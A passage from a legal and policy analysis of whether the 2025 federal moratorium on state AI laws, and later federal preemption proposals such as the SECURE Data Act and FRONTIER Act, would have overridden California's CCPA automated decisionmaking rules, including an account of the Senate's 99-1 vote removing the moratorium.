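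Take a California employer that buys software trained on the records of past employees. The software gives each job applicant a score, and the employer rejects everyone below a cut-off without anyone reviewing the applications. Part of the score reflects how soon the applicant is likely to look for another job. (A lender would be a more complicated example, because the CCPA exempts much of the data that financial institutions handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.)

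The ADMT rules apply because the software replaces human judgment and hiring is a significant decision. The employer cannot rely on the exception for hiring tools, which covers only tools that assess performance at work, because the California Privacy Protection Agency's definition of performance excludes an interest in other jobs. The employer must notify applicants and, unless it offers an appeal to a human, must also let them opt out.

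Under the moratorium, the software would count as an automated decision system because it uses a statistical model to produce a score that replaces a human decision. A vendor that sells it nationally has put it into interstate commerce. A rule that makes the employer explain the software, and stop using it on anyone who objects, is a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" it. California therefore could not have enforced the rule unless an exception applied.

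The criminal exemption does not cover the ADMT rules, because the CCPA punishes violations with fines and civil penalties. If a law must meet all three of the other conditions to be exempt, the rules do not qualify, because their purpose is to give people control over automated decisions, not to promote such decisions.

On the more generous reading, the agency has an argument. The bill's test is whether a generally applicable law treats comparable systems "in the same manner". California's definition covers any computation that replaces human judgment, from a neural network to a spreadsheet, so the agency could have said that it treated all such technologies alike. Frazier and Thierer's own advice to the states supports this argument. They suggested that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending strengthen its discrimination laws for "all automated decision-making systems used in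 lending", which they described as technology-neutral. The advice was poor, because the bill protected automated decision systems by name, and a law aimed at all of them would have targeted what Congress was shielding.

The agency's argument has a similar weakness. An employer must give applicants an ADMT notice if it leaves the choice among them to software, but not if its recruiters read every application, so the duty arises only because a machine made the decision. It is difficult to call this duty generally applicable, even though it is part of a general privacy law, because the bill's test applied to each requirement and not just to the statute as a whole. Frazier and Thierer accepted this when they wrote that the principles of a privacy law would stand but an "AI-targeted overlay might not". The agency's best reply would have been that a human recruiter is not a "system", so the proper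 comparison is with simple hand-written programs, which the rules treat the same way as AI. A court might have accepted this reply, but only after rejecting the ordinary meaning of "and".

The CCPA's right to delete, by contrast, governs the keeping of personal information, so most courts would probably have held that it does not regulate AI and that the moratorium did not affect it. If a rejected applicant asks an employer to erase her application, the employer must do so, subject to some exceptions, whether software scored the application or a recruiter read it. The same is probably true of the law that gives Californians a new way to delete data held by data brokers. Its author, state senator Josh Becker, was worried about the law and asked in The Markup whether the moratorium would override it.

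Even the deletion request faced some risk. If the employer had used the job application to train its software, it could have argued that the request regulated an AI system's data, and the bill's exceptions mention "data-handling" requirements. If a court had agreed, the outcome would have depended on how it read the word "and" in the exceptions, because the right to delete treats all technology alike but does not exist to promote AI. The reading of the exceptions mattered more for the general parts of the CCPA than for the ADMT rules, which were at serious risk under almost any reading.

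The moratorium would have barred enforcement, so the board could still have adopted the ADMT rules in July 2025. But the budget bill became law on 4 July 2025, and a ten-year ban from that day would have run until July 2035, eight and a half years after businesses were due to comply. Colorado, Virginia and other states probably couldn't have enforced their opt-out rights either, at least where the profiling met the federal definition, because those rights also depend on automated processing.

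### The presumption against preemption

Courts sometimes presume that Congress does not intend to displace the states' traditional powers, such as consumer protection, unless that is its "clear and manifest purpose". In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) traced the presumption to the Supreme Court's 1947 decision in *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* and cited *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), in which the Court read a statute's preemption wording narrowly. Frazier and Thierer thought the presumption might lead courts to apply the moratorium only to laws whose direct subject is AI.

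The presumption against preemption would have been valuable for the right to delete. It would have kept that right outside the ban altogether, so the defects in the bill's exceptions would not have mattered. It would have done much less for the rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). Those rules directly regulate automated decisions, and the bill's main clause named automated decision systems, so a court would have had little doubt to resolve. The agency could have used the presumption on the narrower question of what counts as a comparable system.

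The presumption against preemption might not have applied to the moratorium. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court declined to use the presumption for a statute that expressly preempted state law, and looked to the plain wording instead. Frazier and Thierer acknowledged that its role in such cases is disputed.

A constitutional challenge could have preserved the ADMT rules more completely. Hung expected judges to hesitate over a law that blocked state regulation without creating a federal scheme to replace it. He argued partly that the moratorium left its key terms undefined, which is wrong for the House text, but he made a stronger point by citing *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). In that case the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give orders to state legislatures, and struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting. A ban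 on enforcing state law looks rather like such an order. However, the Court also approved of the Airline Deregulation Act, which is likewise worded as a command to the states, because in effect it gives airlines a right to operate free of state rules. AI companies would have claimed that the moratorium gave them the same kind of right.

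## How the Senate removed the moratorium, and the agency's later fights

The Senate took the moratorium out of the budget bill, so no court had to interpret it. The sponsors' first obstacle in the Senate was the Byrd rule, which lets any senator object to a provision in a reconciliation bill if it changes neither federal spending nor revenue, or if its effect on them is merely incidental to some other policy. The parliamentarian advises the Senate on whether a provision breaks the rule, and the majority normally follows that advice. Keeping a provision that breaks the rule takes 60 votes.

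The House's ban was easy to challenge with such an objection. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper from the Democratic side of the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the ban had no effect on the federal budget. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, found a "clear incompatibility" between the ban and the reconciliation rules. It thought Republicans would have to either hope that no senator objected, which was unlikely, or pressure the parliamentarian.

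### Cruz's broadband condition

Cruz, whose committee was responsible for this part of the bill, rewrote the provision. Under his text, released on 5 June 2025, states could still enforce their AI laws, but they would have to pause enforcement for ten years to receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending internet access. The bill would add $500 million to that fund. The House had attached its ban to a different $500 million, for the Commerce Department's computers. According to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025), the change was made in anticipation that the House's ban would probably violate the Byrd rule.

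The parliamentarian approved the new version in a ruling announced on 21 June, as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025) reported. The moratorium could now pass by a simple majority. She then reopened her review because Democrats and other observers thought the text put the whole $42.45 billion at risk, not just the new money. On 27 June she cleared it again, but only if the conditions applied to the new $500 million alone, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

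People disagreed to the end about whether the text met that test. Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at LawAI, thought a court would most likely read it as covering all the broadband money, and said their concerns still applied to the version of 30 June. The government had already promised the original $42.45 billion to the states, but Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* explained that the Commerce Department could have taken back a state's share if the state accepted any of the new money and then broke the moratorium. Cruz's office denied that the text put existing money at risk.

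In May, Kemp had objected in passing that the moratorium had nothing to do with the budget. The parliamentarian's published rulings do not settle whether he was right, because he was writing about the House's outright ban and she ruled on Cruz's funding condition. Kemp's objection was no longer much use against the Senate's version. But Cruz is unlikely to have replaced a nationwide ban with one that states could decline if he had expected the ban to survive, so his rewrite is good evidence that Kemp was right about the House text.

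The rewrite also changed what California stood to lose. If only the new money was at stake, an average of $10 million per state, California could have turned it down and still enforced the ADMT rules. Giving up its share of the whole fund would have been much harder.

### The compromise and the vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had long worked on children's online safety, was one of four Republican senators who vocally opposed the moratorium from the start of the Senate debate. At the end of June she negotiated a compromise with Cruz. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the pause would last five years and stay linked to broadband money, but states could still enforce laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses.

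The compromise also restricted state laws that burden the use of AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned that this vague standard might lead to many lawsuits and so produce a new patchwork. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, called the provision "Section 230 on steroids", referring to the federal law that shields online platforms from much of the liability for what their users post.

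Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. On the evening of 30 June, she submitted an amendment to remove the moratorium, joined by Cantwell, Republican Susan Collins of Maine and Democrat Ed Markey of Massachusetts. The Senate adopted it early on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, with Republican Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote against. The House could still have put the moratorium back, but some of its Republicans, including Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, had said they would not support a final bill that contained it. The House passed the Senate's version on 3 July.

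### What moved the senators

Blackburn's reasons are the best documented. In a statement quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, she spoke of parents trying to protect their children online and of "the creative community in Tennessee". She also had a state law to defend, the ELVIS Act of 2024, which gives people rights over the use of their voice, including computer simulations of it. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* listed it among the laws the moratorium might block. The compromise had exemptions for children and for artists, but Blackburn decided they were too weak.

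Axios reported that some other Republicans thought their states had valuable AI rules, and that some objected to putting popular broadband grants at risk. Cruz had tied the moratorium to those grants to get it past the Byrd rule, but doing so added to Republican opposition.

Privacy came up mainly as an example of Congress's failure to act. "We have not passed online privacy," Blackburn said on the Senate floor. She then named other stalled bills and said the states had acted instead. The state legislators had made the same argument in June.

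Cantwell came closer to the agency's concern. In her summary, she warned that the moratorium would block the parts of state privacy laws that deal with profiling and risk assessments, and she named California among 17 states with such rules. Including California was premature, since its rules were still in draft. She expected the rest of those privacy laws to survive. *Ten Years of Total Immunity* went further and claimed that companies could have collected Californians' biometric data without consent, in violation of the CCPA. Cantwell's narrower reading is more convincing, because most of the CCPA is not about AI.

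There is no sign that the agency's letter influenced the vote. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* credits 17 Republican governors, 40 attorneys general, and groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Neither it nor the sponsors' published statements on the vote mention the agency. *Ten Years of Total Immunity* quotes the attorneys general's letter but not Kemp's. These omissions are not very surprising, because Kemp had written to a House committee. His arguments could have reached senators through the June joint letter, but nothing in the public record shows that they did.

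### Why 99 to 1 overstates the opposition

Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium. After the compromise collapsed, he suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no count, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. By then the moratorium was almost certain to fail, because four Republicans were enough to defeat it if all the Democrats opposed it. Its remaining supporters therefore had little to gain by going on record for an unpopular measure.

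Many who opposed the moratorium also favoured preemption in some form. Kohler (2025), in *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?*, quotes Blackburn as saying that Congress could not block the states "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation", such as a children's safety law and an online privacy framework. Cantwell said that the vote would let Congress work on a national framework for AI, and in 2024 she had co-written the American Privacy Rights Act, whose preemption of state law the agency opposed. The vote suggests that a ban on state laws with nothing in their place was hard to defend in public, but it is weak evidence of how senators would vote on preemption that came with a federal law.

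### The defence bill and the executive order

Kohler thought the defeat might deter Congress from trying again soon. Less than five months later, in mid-November 2025, House leaders proposed adding a moratorium on state AI and ADMT laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential to pass. On 19 November, a draft executive order began to circulate that would create a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

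CalPrivacy opposed both proposals the next day. Kemp said that they would "rob millions of Californians of rights they already enjoy", almost the words he had used about Americans in May. The description fitted California better this time because the ADMT rules were now final, though not yet in force. The agency also made an argument that Kemp had earlier left undeveloped, that both proposals would restrict state law "without putting any comparable federal protections in place". It wrongly said that the Senate had rejected a five-year ban. The provision that the Senate removed would have lasted ten years, and the five-year term came from the abandoned compromise.

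After the attempt to use the defence bill failed, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. According to Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, the order told the Justice Department to go after states that had passed their own AI protections. Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, reported that it also instructed the White House's science office to recommend a federal law preempting state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy.

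An executive order threatens California's rules less than a moratorium would have, because the president cannot suspend a state law by himself. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal statute displaces the law, and Congress had passed no general AI statute for the department to rely on. In March 2026, the White House published its recommendations, which called on Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to preserve some state authority. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* described the recommendations as more nuanced than blanket preemption.

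### The SECURE Data Act

In April 2026 House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, which would set national rules for consumer data, along with a companion bill for financial data. Kemp wrote to Guthrie and Pallone again on 27 April, objecting that the bill would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions (CalPrivacy, 2026).

Much of the letter repeats the agency's arguments from May 2025. Kemp asked for a federal floor instead of a ceiling, invoked the voters who passed Proposition 24, cited HIPAA, and noted that strict privacy laws had not stopped California from becoming one of the world's largest economies. He also put the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which he had left out in May, back on his list of federal laws that let states go further. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's interpretive rule of October 2025 had since weakened that example.

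Most of the new material compares the bill with California's law, which Kemp could not have done with the moratorium because it contained no federal protections to compare. He raised these differences, among others:

- A dozen states, California included, make businesses honour a signal from a person's browser that opts them out of the sale of their data everywhere at once. The bill would only have the Commerce Department study such signals for three years.
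- California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened in January 2026, lets people tell all registered data brokers to delete their information in one step. More than 280,000 Californians had used it by late April. The bill has no equivalent.
- Businesses could charge for, or ignore, a person's privacy requests after the second in a year.
- California requires risk assessments when a business's use of personal data poses a significant risk to privacy. The bill requires none and would stop states from requiring them.

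Kemp did not mention the rights to notice, access and opt-out under the ADMT rules. The agency wrote those rules under the CCPA, so preemption this broad would probably have threatened them too. He may have chosen DROP as his example because people were already using it but could not yet use their ADMT rights.

The agency itself also had more at stake than in 2025. Under the bill, only the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, so the agency would have lost much of its work. Kemp's comparisons could still be right, but this is a reason to check them against the views of people with less at stake. In *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC told a House subcommittee on 3 June that weak rules combined with broad preemption are worse than no federal privacy law.

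For Californians, that is probably right. It is less clear for people in the other states, more than half of which have no comprehensive privacy law. The SECURE Data Act would take protections from Californians, but unlike the moratorium, it would also give new rights to people who have few now. Kemp did not discuss that tradeoff. On the other hand, the moratorium would have expired, whereas ordinary preemption replaces state law permanently, as the Center for American Progress (2025) noted in a report on the defence bill proposal.

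A federal floor would avoid the trade, but it would not give businesses the single set of rules that the bill's supporters want. *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (IANS, 2026) reports that supporters told the subcommittee that replacing 22 state laws with one standard would simplify compliance, especially for small firms. Guthrie repeated his argument from the year before, saying, "We're competing with China to innovate." As a middle option, Congress could preempt most state privacy laws but exempt certain kinds, the Congressional Research Service notes. Such exemptions could protect DROP or the ADMT rules without leaving everything to the states.

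The day before the hearing, the agency signed a second letter against the bill, along with Hawaii's consumer protection department and the attorneys general of 16 states. Only six attorneys general had signed the June 2025 joint letter. In CalPrivacy's *The California Privacy Protection Agency Opposes Federal Legislation* (2026), Kemp said a strong federal privacy law "is worth pursuing" if it does not take away rights that people already depend on.

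### Federal preemption in December 2026

Congress has still not passed a general law that overrides state rules on privacy or automated decisions. The proposal with the most bipartisan support, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would not override California's ADMT rules. Obernolte, who helped draft the 2025 moratorium, and Trahan, who opposed it, published a discussion draft of the Act on 4 June 2026. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California could therefore still regulate an employer's use of AI to score job applicants.

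In July the two introduced a narrower bill drawn from that draft. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers to disclose, audit and report catastrophic risks, which the bill defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, and the bill names privacy law as one way to do so, as long as they impose no substantive duties on how developers build, test or release their models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the intended targets.

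The wording leaves room for a broader reading. ARI, Brad Carson's group, warned that drafting problems could extend the preemption to laws that protect patients and consumers, and that the preemption has no end date. The clause on incident reporting, for example, covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not only catastrophic ones. A developer might cite it against a state's data breach law but would probably lose, because the bill also spares general laws that do not target AI developers. The risk to the ADMT rules looks even smaller because the FRONTIER Act, unlike the House's 2025 text, does not name automated decision systems as something states cannot regulate.

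The midterm elections of November 2026 made another moratorium less likely. Democrats won both chambers and will take control in January, so Republicans cannot pass one through reconciliation for at least two years. Bracy reported in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that Omer Tene expects new momentum for rules on AI safety and automated decision-making that draw on those of California and other Democratic states. Hashim (2026) predicts in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that a stronger AI safety law will come in early 2027, with narrower preemption than in the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan is already revising. Trump could veto any such bill.

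A federal privacy law is the greater risk for the agency, and the elections did not remove that risk. Pallone, who tried to strike the moratorium in committee, is in line to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In 2022 he sponsored the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which the agency opposed. The Center for American Progress, which fought the moratorium, has cited recent federal privacy bills, including Pallone's, as examples of more thoughtful preemption. If Pallone revives his bill, the agency may have to argue for a federal floor against its allies from 2025.
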